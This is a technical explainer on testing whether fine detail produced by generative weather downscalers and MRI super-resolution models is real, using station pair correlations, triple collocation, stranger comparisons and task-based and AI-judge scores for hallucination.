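Where the sensors are placed has a much larger effect. Airports measure wind 10 m above open ground, but home weather stations are often lower or sheltered. HRRR's wind error is 1.35 m/s at airports and 2.48 m/s at home stations, whereas Vernier's single-map version, which was trained on all stations, has errors of 1.09 and 0.68 m/s. Home stations and a collection of regional networks supply 89% of the wind readings in that test. In the withheld squares, Vernier's ensemble average has a 59% lower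 wind error than HRRR, and part of this improvement must come from allowing for sheltered sensors rather than resolving finer weather. The physical formula that Vernier starts from already multiplies the forecast wind by about 0.4.

It is therefore unclear which wind the map depicts. When the researchers trained only on airport winds, the error at unseen airports hardly changed (1.12 instead of 1.14 m/s), but the model overestimated the wind at home stations by 1.5 m/s. A fire crew on an open ridge might still prefer the airport-trained model, although its average score across all stations is much worse.

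Filtering the readings also involves judgment. Shah and colleagues rejected sensors that reported wind speeds below 1 m/s at least 95% of the time, which removed 6.7% of the wind data. They also discarded readings that differed from the HRRR analysis by more than six standard deviations. This second filter could remove real local extremes that the coarse model missed, but it affected at most 0.15% of the readings.

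### Comparing pairs of stations

Two stations less than 3 km apart usually lie in the same HRRR cell, so the coarse forecast barely distinguishes them. Shah and colleagues use this to test fine detail. For stations $i$ and $j$ with readings $y$ and predictions $\hat{y}$, they compute

$$R_{\text{pair}} = \text{Corr}\big(y_i - y_j,\; \hat{y}_i - \hat{y}_j\big)$$

over many pairs and hours. They do this separately for distances of 0.1–1, 1–2 and 2–3 km and average the three results. If a forecast is 2 m/s too high at both stations, the error cancels in the difference.

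Suppose there is a station in each half of the two-pixel cell. The regression output always predicts a difference of 0, while a generative model predicts $+2$ or $-2$ independently of the true difference. Both models have a mean absolute error of 1 per pixel. Neither has a positive pair correlation, because that requires predicting which slope gets the stronger wind better than chance.

To find out what Vernier's fine detail contributes, the researchers averaged its finished maps over coarser cells, interpolated them back to 100 m and scored them at the same withheld stations:

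| Map | Wind error (m/s) | Pair correlation, wind | Temperature error (°C) | Pair correlation, temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vernier at 100 m | 0.85 | 0.47 | 1.28 | 0.54 |
| Averaged to 500 m | 0.85 | 0.43 | 1.28 | 0.51 |
| Averaged to 1 km | 0.86 | 0.36 | 1.29 | 0.45 |
| Averaged to 2 km | 0.88 | 0.23 | 1.32 | 0.33 |
| Averaged to 3 km | 0.89 | 0.14 | 1.34 | 0.23 |
| HRRR, interpolated | 1.97 | 0.06 | 1.71 | 0.19 |

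Averaging the map to 3 km preserves 96% of Vernier's improvement in wind error. Nearly all of that improvement therefore comes from correcting the general level of the wind, and a developer who reported only station errors could not show that the 100 m grid was worth having. The same averaging reduces the pair correlation by more than two thirds overall, and from 0.49 to 0.05 for stations less than 1 km apart.

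The same test shows something similar for two simpler methods, a network that corrects HRRR without any information about the land surface and the physical formula that Vernier starts from. Their wind errors are almost identical (0.99 and 1.00 m/s), but their pair correlations are 0.10 and 0.35.

The results are stronger evidence for detail at roughly 1 km than at 100 m. Averaging the output to 500 m worsens the results only slightly, and few stations are close enough together to test finer detail. In a related test over the training years, the closest distance band contained 198 pairs of temperature stations, with a median separation of 0.67 km. Shah and colleagues therefore say that the pair test does not establish an effective resolution of 100 m.

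A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the contrasts. Vernier's ensemble average reproduced 31–44% of the observed variation over time in the wind contrast between two stations. Averaging over uncertain outcomes normally weakens variation in this way.

### Why a simple correction scores so well

Weather services have long corrected forecasts at individual stations with model output statistics (MOS), which fit a straight line to past forecasts and readings. For a forecast $x$, the corrected value at station $i$ is

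$$\hat{y}_i = a_i + b_i x.$$

Shah and colleagues fitted such lines to each station's record from 2017 to 2025, separately for four times of day. They compared the results with the version of Vernier trained on the same stations. The adjusted correlations in the table exclude persistent differences between the stations in each pair.

| Forecast for 2026 | Wind error (m/s) | Wind pair correlation | Adjusted | Temperature pair correlation | Adjusted |
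|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRRR | 1.91 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| HRRR with MOS | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Vernier, ensemble average | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.63 |

On the first two measures for wind, a straight line does as well as a neural network with more than 100 million parameters. To see why, take two stations that share the forecast $x$. MOS predicts the difference

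$$\hat{y}_i - \hat{y}_j = (a_i - a_j) + (b_i - b_j)\,x.$$

If one station is sheltered and the other exposed, every forecast from the lines includes this contrast. The contrast accounts for much of the observed difference, so the correlation is high even though the method has no information about terrain.

The adjusted version subtracts each pair's average difference from both the readings and the predictions, separately for each six-hour part of the day. Within each part, MOS predicts only $(b_i - b_j)(x - \bar{x})$, a contrast that grows or shrinks with the coarse forecast. This is partly right for wind, because shelter acts like a multiplier. It works less well for temperature, where the contrast may depend on whether cold air has pooled on the valley floor that night. Vernier, which receives terrain and several weather variables, keeps most of its temperature correlation.

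The result depends on what counts as persistent. Removing only one average per pair gives MOS a score of 0.42 for wind, the same as Vernier's single-map version, because MOS has learned the regular swing between day and night. Removing a separate average for each part of the day gives MOS 0.31 and the single-map version 0.38.

MOS needs a station's history, so it cannot produce a map. At stations in the withheld squares, the adjustment lowers the wind correlation of Vernier's ensemble average from 0.51 to 0.24, compared with 0.16 for the physical formula and 0.05 for HRRR. The lost correlation partly reflects terrain, since a ridge is windier than a valley on most days, but it also reflects hedges and mast heights.

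The comparison with MOS also helps interpret Vernier's lead over other forecasts. In the test on familiar stations, the global model WeatherNext 3 had a wind error of 1.32 m/s, twice Vernier's. WeatherNext 3 had trained on stations for temperature and dew point but not for wind, and the MOS results show how much such calibration improves wind forecasts. Where both models had trained on stations, the gap was small. Vernier was better for temperature (1.18 against 1.26 °C) and slightly worse for dew point (1.52 against 1.46 °C).

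### What a model draws where no station stands

When a network trains only on station readings, the training loss does not penalize errors away from the stations. Shah and colleagues found blotchy noise in the maps from a U-Net. Maps from ConvCNP, a network designed for sparse data, showed land-cover boundaries and thin lines along drainage channels. Even Vernier's wind maps showed the outlines of farm fields when it was trained without a remedy for this problem.

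Vernier has two safeguards against such patterns. It starts from a physical estimate $P$, called the physics prior, and learns only a correction to it:

$$\hat{Y} = P + \Delta.$$

For wind, the prior interpolates the HRRR forecast to 100 m, then changes the result as little as possible so that air flows over and around the terrain without piling up or vanishing. For temperature, it lowers the temperature with height at a rate that depends on how stable the air is. Where the learned correction is small, the map still has a physically plausible structure.

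The other safeguard is a spectral loss, a training penalty for having too much fine-scale variation in the wind. If $E_b$ is the power of the predicted wind in a band of wavelengths $b$, and $E_b^{P}$ is that of the prior, the penalty is the average over five bands of

$$\left[\max\left(0,\; \log\frac{E_b}{2.5\,E_b^{P}}\right)\right]^2.$$

The penalty covers bands from 200 m to 3.2 km and applies only when variation exceeds 2.5 times the prior's. On flat land without the penalty, the satellite summaries explained 71% of the variance at 200–800 m in the part of the wind that the network added to the prior. This fell to 30% with the penalty.

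Yet the version with the field outlines scored better at validation stations, where the penalty raised the wind error from 0.836 to 0.853 m/s and lowered the pair correlation from 0.538 to 0.507. Some of the suppressed detail may have been real, since crops and trees do slow the wind. Or the network may have used land cover to estimate how sheltered each station was, which would improve scores at stations without improving the map. In the 2026 test, the penalty did not lower the correlation adjusted for persistent differences, which fits the second explanation but does not prove it.

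The penalty depends on the quality of its reference, a prior that ignores surface roughness and so contains little information about flat land. In the withheld Great Plains, the penalty reduced the pair correlation for wind from 0.44 to 0.33. The prior also has almost no variation below about 250 m, so the limit for the finest band was set by extrapolating the prior's spectrum. Temperature and dew point had no such penalty.

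The competing models also differ less clearly in their scores at held-out stations than in their maps. In withheld squares during the training years, the adjusted wind correlation of Vernier's ensemble average was only 0.02 higher than the U-Net's, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.05. In 2026, the ensemble averages of Vernier and ConvCNP had pair correlations of 0.51 and 0.48 for wind, while their single members had 0.41 and 0.24. The gap is wider for single members because ConvCNP's are noisy from pixel to pixel.

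Some conditions remain poorly tested, including strong winds and terrain with few stations. When stations in the operational test measured more than 8 m/s, Vernier's forecasts were 2.5–3.3 m/s too low on average. Selecting hours by measured wind makes almost any cautious forecast look too low. When the researchers grouped the hours by HRRR's forecast instead, the bias stayed within 0.2 m/s, but a crew caught in an unexpectedly strong wind would still have received a forecast that was too low.

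Denser references also have problems. Thermal images from the ECOSTRESS instrument show the temperature of the ground, not the air 2 m above it, and fine-scale physical models have biases. A temporary line of wind gauges across a few ridges would be a more direct test.

### A downscaler that never trained on stations

In *Universal Diffusion-Based Probabilistic Downscaling* (2026), Molinaro, Siegenheim and colleagues used stations only for evaluation. They trained a diffusion model to turn ERA5 fields into those of CERRA, a European reconstruction of past weather at about 5 km resolution. They then applied it without retraining to forecasts from five weather models and scored the results at roughly 10,000 European stations from July 2024 to June 2025.

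No station reading served as a training target, so the network could not inflate its score by learning directly which gauges are sheltered by hedges. The stations are not fully independent of the training data, because ERA5 incorporates surface measurements, but the test period begins after the training data end.

The improvements were much smaller than Vernier's. For forecasts from AI models, the ensemble average reduced the typical temperature error by 5–14% at short range and 2–6% later. It reduced the wind error by 3–8% for AI models and 4–9% for physics-based ones. For temperature forecasts from ECMWF's physics-based model, the gain had almost disappeared after a day.

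These numbers cannot show whether the 5 km detail is in the right place. A correction for terrain height or a constant bias could produce gains of this size, and Molinaro and colleagues compare their maps with raw forecasts rather than MOS. They also do not coarsen the output again or compare pairs of stations. In Vernier's case, removing all detail finer than 3 km raised the wind error by only about 5%, so an overall gain of a few percent is compatible with either excellent or nearly useless detail.

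The gains in CRPS were larger, often 15–30% at short range. But each raw forecast is a single value, and CRPS rewards a spread that reflects the forecast's uncertainty. In the two-pixel cell, an ensemble containing both orders scores 0.5 at either pixel, compared with 1 for the single value $m$, even though the ensemble contains no information about which slope gets the stronger wind.

### Estimating errors from three imperfect sources

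So far the station has played the part of the truth. Triple collocation, which Ad Stoffelen proposed in 1998, does without a trusted source. It takes three sources that measure the same quantity at the same places and times, and estimates the random error of each. *Summarizing multiple aspects of triple collocation analysis in a single diagram*, a 2024 paper by that title, describes each source $i$ as

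$$x_i = a_i + b_i\,\theta + \varepsilon_i.$$

Here $\theta$ is the unknown truth, $a_i$ a constant offset, $b_i$ a scale factor and $\varepsilon_i$ a random error. The method assumes that the errors average zero and are unrelated to the truth and to one another. The covariance of two sources then contains only the truth that they share, while the variance of one source also contains its error:

$$\text{Cov}(x_1,x_2) = b_1 b_2\,\sigma_\theta^2, \qquad \text{Var}(x_1) = b_1^2\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_{\varepsilon_1}^2.$$

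To isolate the error, one needs $b_1^2\sigma_\theta^2$. Multiplying two covariances and dividing by the third gives exactly this, because $b_2$, $b_3$ and one factor of $\sigma_\theta^2$ cancel. So

$$\sigma_{\varepsilon_1}^2 = \text{Var}(x_1) - \frac{\text{Cov}(x_1,x_2)\,\text{Cov}(x_1,x_3)}{\text{Cov}(x_2,x_3)}.$$

Suppose the true wind has a variance of 4 (in m²/s²). A new map has an error variance of 1, and an older map from an independent source has one of 0.5. A sheltered station measures half the true wind, with an error variance of 0.5. An evaluator who knows none of this can still compute the variances of the three records, which are 5 for the new map, 4.5 for the older map and 1.5 for the station. The covariance of the two maps is 4, and that of each map with the station is 2. The error variances follow:

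- New map: $5 - \dfrac{4 \times 2}{2} = 1$
- Older map: $4.5 - \dfrac{4 \times 2}{2} = 0.5$
- Station: $1.5 - \dfrac{2 \times 2}{4} = 0.5$

All three are correct despite the shelter, because the scale factor cancels. If the evaluator had instead subtracted the station's readings from the new map, the differences would have had a variance of 2.5, which combines both errors with the effect of the shelter.

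The 2024 paper applies the method to the amount of dust, smoke and other particles in the air over the western Atlantic, where no ground instrument could serve as a reference. It uses 2,344 cases in which two aircraft instruments and a satellite observed nearly the same place. The estimated standard error was 0.027 for the laser instrument and 0.064 for the polarimeter. The laser instrument also had the smaller error in earlier campaigns that had a ground-based reference.

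### When the sources share errors

Now let the new map be a model that trained on the older one and learned to reproduce its errors. The new map's error variance is still 1, but half of it is now a copy of the older map's error. The covariance of the two maps rises from 4 to 4.5, and the formula treats the shared error as truth:

| Source | True error variance | Estimate with shared errors |
|---|---|---|
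| New map | 1 | 0.5 |
| Older map | 0.5 | 0 |
| Station | 0.5 | 0.61 |

The new map appears twice as accurate as it is, its teacher appears perfect, and the only independent source takes some of the blame.

Shared errors are common in practice. *The Impact on Triple/N-Way Collocation-Based Validation of Remote Sensing Products* (Balasubramaniam and Ruf, 2025) examines four records of wind over the ocean. One of them, ERA5, incorporates winds from two of the satellite instruments and was used to calibrate a third satellite record. In simulations based on these records, the effect depended on which sources shared errors. A correlation between the errors of the reference and one other source changed the estimates by less than 5%. When the two other sources shared errors, the method broke down at a correlation of about 30% in one set-up and 50% in another.

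Shared inputs can have the same effect as shared training data. *Triple collocation validates CONUS-wide evapotranspiration inferred from atmospheric conditions* (McCormick, Sanders and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much water evaporates from soil and plants across the United States on a 4 km grid. Satellites cannot measure this directly, so triple collocation is an obvious choice for checking the estimate. Over large areas, the new estimate performed as well as or better than three established ones. But it takes its radiation data from ERA5-Land, which is also one of the three. In any comparison that includes both, an error in the radiation data could make them agree even when both are wrong.

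Vernier would have the same problem in a triplet with HRRR and station readings, because it corrects HRRR's forecast and probably inherits some of HRRR's errors, even at stations not used in its training.

Differences in resolution cause another failure, even when all errors are independent. Let a perfect fine map record $m+d$ in the left pixel of the two-pixel cell, while two coarse sources record only $m$. If $m$ varies from cell to cell with variance $V$, the fine map has a variance of $V+1$ and all covariances equal $V$. The formula gives the fine map an error variance of

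$$(V+1) - \frac{V \times V}{V} = 1,$$

although it makes no errors. Its correct detail counts as noise because neither of the other sources contains it, and a blurred map would score better. If one of the coarse sources is replaced by a station in the left pixel, the covariance between the station and the fine map rises to $V+1$, and the fine map's estimated error falls to 0. A station can therefore confirm the fine detail, but only at the point where it stands.

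## Does the fine detail in a medical scan belong to this patient?

A second MRI scan of the same person can be used to check a brain image everywhere, whereas a weather station can be used to check a map only at the station's location. Khole and colleagues used such pairs of scans to study portable 64-millitesla scanners. The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared one of these, the Hyperfine Swoop, for bedside brain imaging, according to Khateri and colleagues. Comparing a generative model's output with a scan from a 3-tesla (3T) hospital scanner can show whether the folds and vessels the model adds are the patient's own.

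That depends on how much fine structure the portable scan contains, and on whether a model can infer more from what it has learned about other brains. Khole and colleagues first measured the scans' content without a model, then tested what models added.

### The finest scale that two scanners share

Khole and colleagues aligned each person's two scans and computed the Fourier shell correlation, which shows how well two volumes agree at each spatial scale. Structure that only the 3T scanner recorded lowers the correlation. The finest shared scale is where the correlation drops below the half-bit threshold and stays there for two shells in a row. They express this scale as a half-pitch, which is half a wavelength, or the width of one band in a pattern of alternating light and dark bands.

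In eight people from a public dataset on Zenodo, the scans agreed down to a median of 3.16 mm (95% interval 2.46–3.61 mm). Images of a different contrast from the same scanner gave 3.19 mm. In 11 people from OpenNeuro, the scans agreed only down to 4.81 mm (3.91–9.38 mm). For comparison, the human cortex is on average about 2.5 mm thick.

The portable scans' pixels are much smaller than these limits. Within a slice, the Zenodo scans have 1.6 mm pixels, which could represent bands 1.6 mm wide, but they agreed with the 3T scan only down to 3.07 mm. Across slices, which are 5 mm apart, they agreed only down to 5.54 mm.

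The half-bit threshold is also lenient. In a shell with 10,000 waves, a correlation of 0.19 is enough to pass, but at that correlation one scan explains under 4% of the variation in the other at that scale. But the limit is an average over the whole brain, and some sharp edges remain visible at finer scales. In one person whose scans agreed down to 3.45 mm overall, a more sensitive test found personal structure at 2.5 mm, probably at places such as the margins of the ventricles.

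Khole and colleagues checked the method by removing all structure finer than a known scale and testing whether the correlation recovered that scale. For half-pitches of 1.5–3 mm, the recovered scale was off by at most 7.5%. At 4 mm the error reached 9–11%, so the OpenNeuro figure lies outside the range in which the method passed this check. Shifting a scan by 1 mm moved the result by only 0.24 mm. Distortion is a bigger problem, because a rigid alignment cannot undo it. In a third dataset, from the US standards institute NIST, the portable scans were so distorted that the correlation was useless. Milder distortion in the other datasets would make the limits look coarser than they are.

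No amount of processing can add information about the patient to a scan. If $X$ is the patient's anatomy, $Y$ the portable scan and $Z$ an image that a model computes from $Y$, then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y),$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. But this inequality limits the total, not the amount at each scale. If large ventricles always came with a particular pattern of folds, a model could infer the folds from the ventricles. Detail below the measured limit could therefore still be right, and finding out requires a test of the output.

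### Simulated portable scans contain too much

Developers seldom have pairs of real scans, so they usually degrade 3T scans instead. Khole and colleagues degraded their 3T scans in three standard ways and measured the finest scale each version shared with the original. They added noise to match the real portable scans. Without this added noise, the degraded scan would contain the same noise as its original, and the two would agree better than any real pair.

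The main simulation deletes spatial frequencies too high for the portable scanner's pixels. On the Zenodo data, its images agreed with the originals down to about 2.0 mm, 1.16 mm finer than the real scans did. The other two simulations, which blur or resample the image, agreed down to scales 0.94 and 0.92 mm finer than the real scans did. On the OpenNeuro data, the main simulation agreed down to a scale 3.1 mm finer than the real scans did.

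Contrast could explain part of this gap. A simulated scan keeps the 3T scan's contrast between tissues, which differs from that of a scan made with a weak magnet, and this may lower the correlation even where no structure is missing. Khole and colleagues therefore matched the brightness of each tissue in the simulated scans to its brightness in the real ones. The gap on the Zenodo data shrank from 1.16 to 0.91 mm but remained positive in all eight people.

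A model trained and tested on simulated scans learns to restore structure between about 2 and 3 mm from traces in its input. In a real scan, those traces are missing or very weak. The model may still draw structure at that scale, but the detail would be invented, even though similar output counted as recovery in the test.

### Comparing the output with a stranger

All brains resemble one another, so an output can correlate with the patient's 3T scan without containing anything specific to the patient. For a simpler case, suppose the stronger wind is on the left in 90% of two-pixel cells, and a model always puts it there. Its output agrees with the true cell 90% of the time, but it agrees with a randomly chosen other cell just as often. The agreement is therefore no evidence that the output contains any information about this cell beyond its average.

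Khole and colleagues apply the same reasoning to brains. They filter the images to keep one range of scales $s$ at a time, and compute

$$D(s) = \text{corr}(\text{output}, \text{own 3T scan}) - \text{corr}(\text{output}, \text{stranger's 3T scan}).$$

Where $D$ is near zero, the detail fits a stranger as well as it fits the patient. Going from coarse to fine, the test finds the first scale at which $D$ is at most 0.05 and is also at most 0.05 at the next scale. Detail at the first of these two scales does not count as specific to the patient.

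The test was checked on hybrid images that combined one person's coarse structure with another's fine structure. The scale it found was either the one where the images switched from one person to the other or one or two steps finer. The finer results favour the model, because they slightly overstate how much of its detail is specific to the person.

They then trained a diffusion model separately on real pairs of scans from 8 people in the Zenodo data and from 21 in the OpenNeuro data. They tested it on two other people from each dataset, drawing 50 outputs per person. They also tested SynthSR, a publicly released model from another group. The table gives the scale at which personal detail ended for each model and, for comparison, for the portable scan. The values are half-pitches in mm, which are half the wavelengths that Khole and colleagues list.

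| Person | Dataset | Portable scan | Diffusion model | SynthSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Zenodo | 2.5 | 8 | 6 |
| B | Zenodo | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| C | OpenNeuro | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | OpenNeuro | 8 | 6 | 5 |

For A, the portable scan contained personal detail down to 2.5 mm, but the diffusion model's output contained it only down to 8 mm. At every scale from 16 to 4 mm, the output also matched A's 3T scan less well than the unprocessed portable scan did. For B, both models' outputs scored 12 mm, the coarsest value the test can give, which means the test found no personal detail in either.

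For C, both models kept the personal structure that was in the scan and invented the rest. For D, both seem to have gone beyond their input. The diffusion model's lead over its input depends on a single range of scales that exceeded the threshold by 0.023, and Khole and colleagues attribute the lead to the removal of noise from coarse structure. SynthSR's lead is spurious because its output had almost no correlation with D and a slightly negative one with the stranger, which made the difference positive. Counting negative correlations as zero changes its result to 8 mm, the same as for the portable scan.

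The 50 outputs for one person failed differently in the two datasets. In the Zenodo data, they agreed with one another, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.95, but resembled the patient no more than they resembled the stranger. In the OpenNeuro data, they differed from one another at fine scales, with correlations near 0.15. A user who compared several outputs could therefore have noticed the problem in the OpenNeuro data but not in the Zenodo data.

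### How far the stranger test can be trusted

The test can detect real detail. When Khole and colleagues applied it to degraded copies of the patients' own 3T scans, it found personal structure down to 1.25 mm in the OpenNeuro data and at every scale in the Zenodo data. Misalignment does not explain the models' failures at half-pitches of 3–12 mm. Shifting a 3T scan by 1 mm left its correlation with the unshifted version at 0.70 or more in that range, while the models' correlations with the truth were between 0.03 and 0.47. At 1.5 mm and below, the shift alone reduced the correlation to 0.4 or less, so the test is not informative about detail that fine.

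The choice of stranger matters more. Khole and colleagues repeated the comparison with each person in the same dataset's training group as the stranger. For A, the diffusion model's result varied from 4 to 8 mm and the portable scan's from 2 to 2.5 mm. These ranges do not overlap, so the conclusion that the model lost personal structure is robust for A. For B, however, the model's range (8–12 mm) overlaps the portable scan's (5–12 mm).

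Only A and C passed every scan-quality check. B's portable scan matched the stranger to about the same scale as it matched B, so the test cannot distinguish invented detail from a badly aligned reference. D's two scans agreed only at unusually coarse scales. C's pass is also doubtful, because C's value came from one alignment method and the normal range from another. When Khole and colleagues used the same method for both, C failed under each method, although one method gave no usable range.

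The wider audit covered 24 trained models from five architectures, but the stranger test worked for only four of them, so all of its evidence comes from those four. They are A, B, C and D, diffusion models that differ in dataset and brightness scaling. Distorted scans ruled out seven of the other models, and the test subjects' scans ruled out the remaining 13. In one of these datasets, the two people set aside for testing were both extreme cases, one with badly aligned scans and one with an implausibly fine result. The usual image scores had not revealed this.

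The evidence for a limit on what the portable scans contain is stronger than the evidence for the claim about models, because it comes from more people and does not depend on any network. The stranger test shows that a few models did not infer personal fine detail from coarse structure. Training on 8 or 21 people gives a network little chance to learn such relationships, if they exist, which could explain the result. SynthSR's similar results make that explanation less likely, but Khole and colleagues tested its standard version. The later version, made for portable scanners, needs an additional scan that these people lacked.

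Standard quality scores barely reflected the problem. The diffusion outputs scored within 1.4 decibels of the unprocessed portable scans on PSNR, a logarithmic form of the mean squared error. On LPIPS, which compares features that a neural network extracts from two images, the outputs scored as well as or better than the portable scans for all four people, including A and B, for whom the model had lost personal structure.

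The spread among the 50 outputs partly predicted where the errors were. At fine scales, a pixel from the tenth with the largest errors had a larger spread than another pixel 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But the spread also correlated with errors measured against the stranger's scan (a rank correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.39 for the patient's own). It mainly marked regions that are hard to reconstruct in any brain.

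Khole and colleagues also scored outputs made for the stranger against the patient, so that all personal detail was certain to be wrong. In the Zenodo data, the spread predicted errors in these outputs as well as it predicted errors in the patient's own, at about 0.7 on the same scale. In the OpenNeuro data, it did worse on the stranger's outputs (0.59 and 0.41, compared with 0.79 and 0.78 for the patient's). The spread was less informative in one dataset than in the other, but a user could not read it as a map of invented content in either.

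### Good image quality and new artifacts

Radiologists might notice errors that the scores don't detect. Kim and colleagues asked experts to pick out deliberately hallucinated brain images, and the experts did no better than chance, but those were research images shown without the patient's other scans.

Hospitals already use neural networks to speed up ordinary MRI. Hakim, Rohner and colleagues evaluated one such product, Deep Resolve Boost, in the *American Journal of Neuroradiology* in 2026. As Iagaru and colleagues quote the study, the accelerated images had good or fair quality in 94.5% of cases, and were at least as good as the standard version in 95.7% of sequences (the separate series of images that make up an MRI exam). But 84.8% of the accelerated sequences contained new artifacts, often in the brainstem and deep grey matter, and existing artifacts were more pronounced in 27.3%.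 The hippocampus, brainstem and cerebellum were also less clearly delineated.

Images can get high ratings for overall quality and still have many new artifacts, because a rating of the whole image mostly reflects noise and sharpness. In two patients, the accelerated images looked slightly better than the standard ones but had bright spots in the temporal lobes that could be mistaken for disease. Other sequences from the same exams, including detailed 3D images, confirmed that there were no lesions.

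An artifact need not be something that a network invented, so Iagaru and colleagues read too much into these figures when they cite them as evidence that hallucinations in MRI are not rare. Siemens Healthineers, which makes the product, describes Deep Resolve Boost as a tool for reducing noise and sells a separate tool, Deep Resolve Sharp, for improving resolution. The company warns users that removing noise can make known artifacts more visible, and that faster scanning moves some of them to unexpected places. For example, a pulsating artery can leave a ghost image where a radiologist isn't used to seeing one. The study's figures combine the effects of the network with those of the faster scan. Separating them would make little difference to a patient with a false bright spot, but it would help in deciding what to fix.

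Haller, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *The Current Status of AI-accelerated MRI Techniques in Clinical Use*, a review in *Radiology*. They think hallucinations are probably rare when scans are sped up two to four times, as is usual in hospitals. They expect radiologists to recognise many of them, because a structure that appears in only one slice or one type of image is suspicious. But they also call the problem poorly investigated and show worrying cases. In one patient, probable tiny metastases disappeared on an accelerated follow-up scan and were visible again on the next standard scan.

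They also show an image in which an experimental super-resolution model added a false lesion, enlarged one fluid-filled space around a blood vessel and erased a smaller one next to it. The image could still have scored as an improvement on a signal-to-noise measurement over a large region.

In daily use, radiologists cannot make the comparison that exposed these errors, because the accelerated sequence normally replaces the standard one. When the software is built into the scanner, the hospital often cannot see the network's input data, as Haller and colleagues point out, so it cannot run a consistency check.

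### Can a reader still find the lesion?

Task-based assessment tests whether a reader, either a radiologist or an algorithm, can use an image for a task such as finding metastases or measuring a tumour, rather than how good the image looks. The evaluator needs to know which lesions are really there, and a different scan, a biopsy or a later exam may reveal this. None of these references has to match the output pixel by pixel.

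Such tests are less common than quality ratings. Haller and colleagues collected 93 published studies of commercial acceleration tools, mostly by asking the vendors. Of these, 94% rated visual quality, but only 29% clearly included a dedicated analysis of small lesions. In one that did, with 94 brain metastases in 33 patients, the accelerated images revealed 92% of the lesions. Lesions smaller than 4 mm that took up little contrast agent were the most likely to be missed.

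A model can achieve excellent sensitivity by hallucinating lesions. If a lesion leaves no trace in the input, a model that draws it for every patient who has it will also draw it for every healthy patient, giving them a false diagnosis. An evaluator therefore has to include people without the lesion and count false alarms.

A model can still help readers when the input does contain evidence, because people miss things in noisy images. Asari, Yasaka and colleagues (2025) tested this with microbleeds, tiny deposits of old blood in the brain, in *Super-Resolution Deep Learning Reconstruction for T2\*-Weighted Images*. They used neural networks to reconstruct images of 69 patients both with and without super-resolution, with a separate 3D sequence as the reference, and report that super-resolution improved detection. *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and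 detection of metastases* (Asari, Yasaka and colleagues, 2025) compared the same two kinds of reconstruction in 47 patients, using three independent readers. Its results also favour super-resolution.

Each comparison reconstructs the same exams in two ways, so the improvement cannot come from additional information about the patient. Lesions probably became easier to see. For example, *Deep Learning-Based Image Quality Enhancement Combining Denoising and Super-Resolution* (2026) reconstructed identical raw breast MRI data with and without Deep Resolve. The measured contrast hardly increased, but readers perceived much better contrast because the software sharpened edges and suppressed noise.

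A good result applies only to the lesion and scanner tested. In Asari and colleagues' images, microbleeds are dark spots in strong contrast to the surrounding tissue, so success with them is not evidence of success with a faint cyst. Task-based tests also need enough patients with the disease, and these are hard to find for rare conditions, where a prior learned from typical brains is most likely to mislead.

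### Measurements that do not need the finest detail

Some tasks depend only on structure that the input contains. Khole and colleagues exempt brain volumes from their criticism because researchers have mainly validated portable scanners on such measurements, which rely on coarse scales.

A volume can be accurate even if its boundary is wrong in detail. Take a round structure with a radius $r$ and divide its surface into $n$ equal patches. If a model misplaces each patch independently by a typical distance $\delta$, inwards or outwards, the typical relative error in the volume is about

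$$\frac{3\delta}{r\sqrt n}.$$

With $r = 10$ mm, $\delta = 1$ mm and 100 patches, this is 3%. The outline is wrong everywhere by about a millimetre, but most of the errors cancel. If the model moves all patches outwards by 1 mm, nothing cancels and the error is about 30%.

Volumes therefore need checking for bias more than for fine detail. Haller and colleagues describe a study of people with multiple sclerosis in which accelerated scans gave a total brain volume 0.9% lower than standard scans, and a volume 4% higher for the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. They cite annual brain volume losses of roughly 1% in healthy people and about 3% in people with Alzheimer's disease. A hospital that switches to accelerated scans between two visits could therefore mistake the software's bias for a year of shrinkage. Using the same method at both visits would remove much of the problem.

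Summary measurements can also match by coincidence or differ without anyone noticing. In *From Pixel Generation to Topological Inference*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sharpen clinical CT images of bone by a factor of about 31 and judge the result by bone measurements instead of pixels. The share of volume filled by bone was almost the same in the output (0.1163) as in the reference (0.1156). The paper calls the result largely consistent, but the tiny struts inside the bone were 41% thicker in the output (10.3 µm) than in the reference (7.3 µm). The paper also gives the normal thickness in humans as 82–284 µm, so the reference value looks wrong. All the output and reference measurements come from a single test patient.

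### Automated judges of hallucination

Human readers are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to use AI models as judges. Most of this work is on photographs. *Hallucination Score* uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, to rate hallucination from 1 to 5, given the coarse input, the output and the true image. Eleven people rated 276 outputs on the same scale. GPT-4o's ratings were about as far from the average human rating as a typical rater's were.

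A single rating does not show which detail was wrong. Ryou, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *VHA*, instead have a vision-language model write short questions and answers about each image, such as what a wall is made of. For a question $q$ with the answer $a$, they calculate how much seeing an image $I$ raises the log-probability that the model gives to the answer:

$$s(I) = \log p(a \mid I, q) - \log p(a \mid q).$$

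If a question comes from the true image and $s$ is much lower for the output, the output has lost or changed something. Additions show up in questions that come from the output, where $s$ is much lower for the true image. The score averages the losses and the additions separately, then adds the two averages. A small network, VHA+, learns to predict the score with less computation.

To test the scores, Ryou and colleagues had 200 people rate 540 outputs from six super-resolution models for hallucination, ignoring sharpness and noise. The table shows the scores' rank correlations with the average human rating.

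| Score | Needs the true image | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| VHA+ | Yes | 0.66 |
| VHA | Yes | 0.62 |
| The prompt from *Hallucination Score* | Yes | 0.54 |
| CLIP, a comparison of image features | Yes | 0.28 |
| PSNR | Yes | 0.16 |
| VisualQuality-R1, an image quality score | No | 0.18 |
| MUSIQ, an image quality score | No | −0.01 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to *Hallucination Score*, because Ryou and colleagues ran its prompt on a much smaller model than GPT-4o. The difference between the dedicated scores and the quality scores is still large. Five quality scores that do not use the true image measure whether an image looks good, which hallucinations usually do. Their correlations were between −0.01 and 0.18.

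Developers can therefore use the scores that work to compare models on test images, but not to check a new image that has no true version. The detector that Kim and colleagues trained for brain scans can check such an image because it needs only the input and the output, though it was much less reliable for details that agree with the input.

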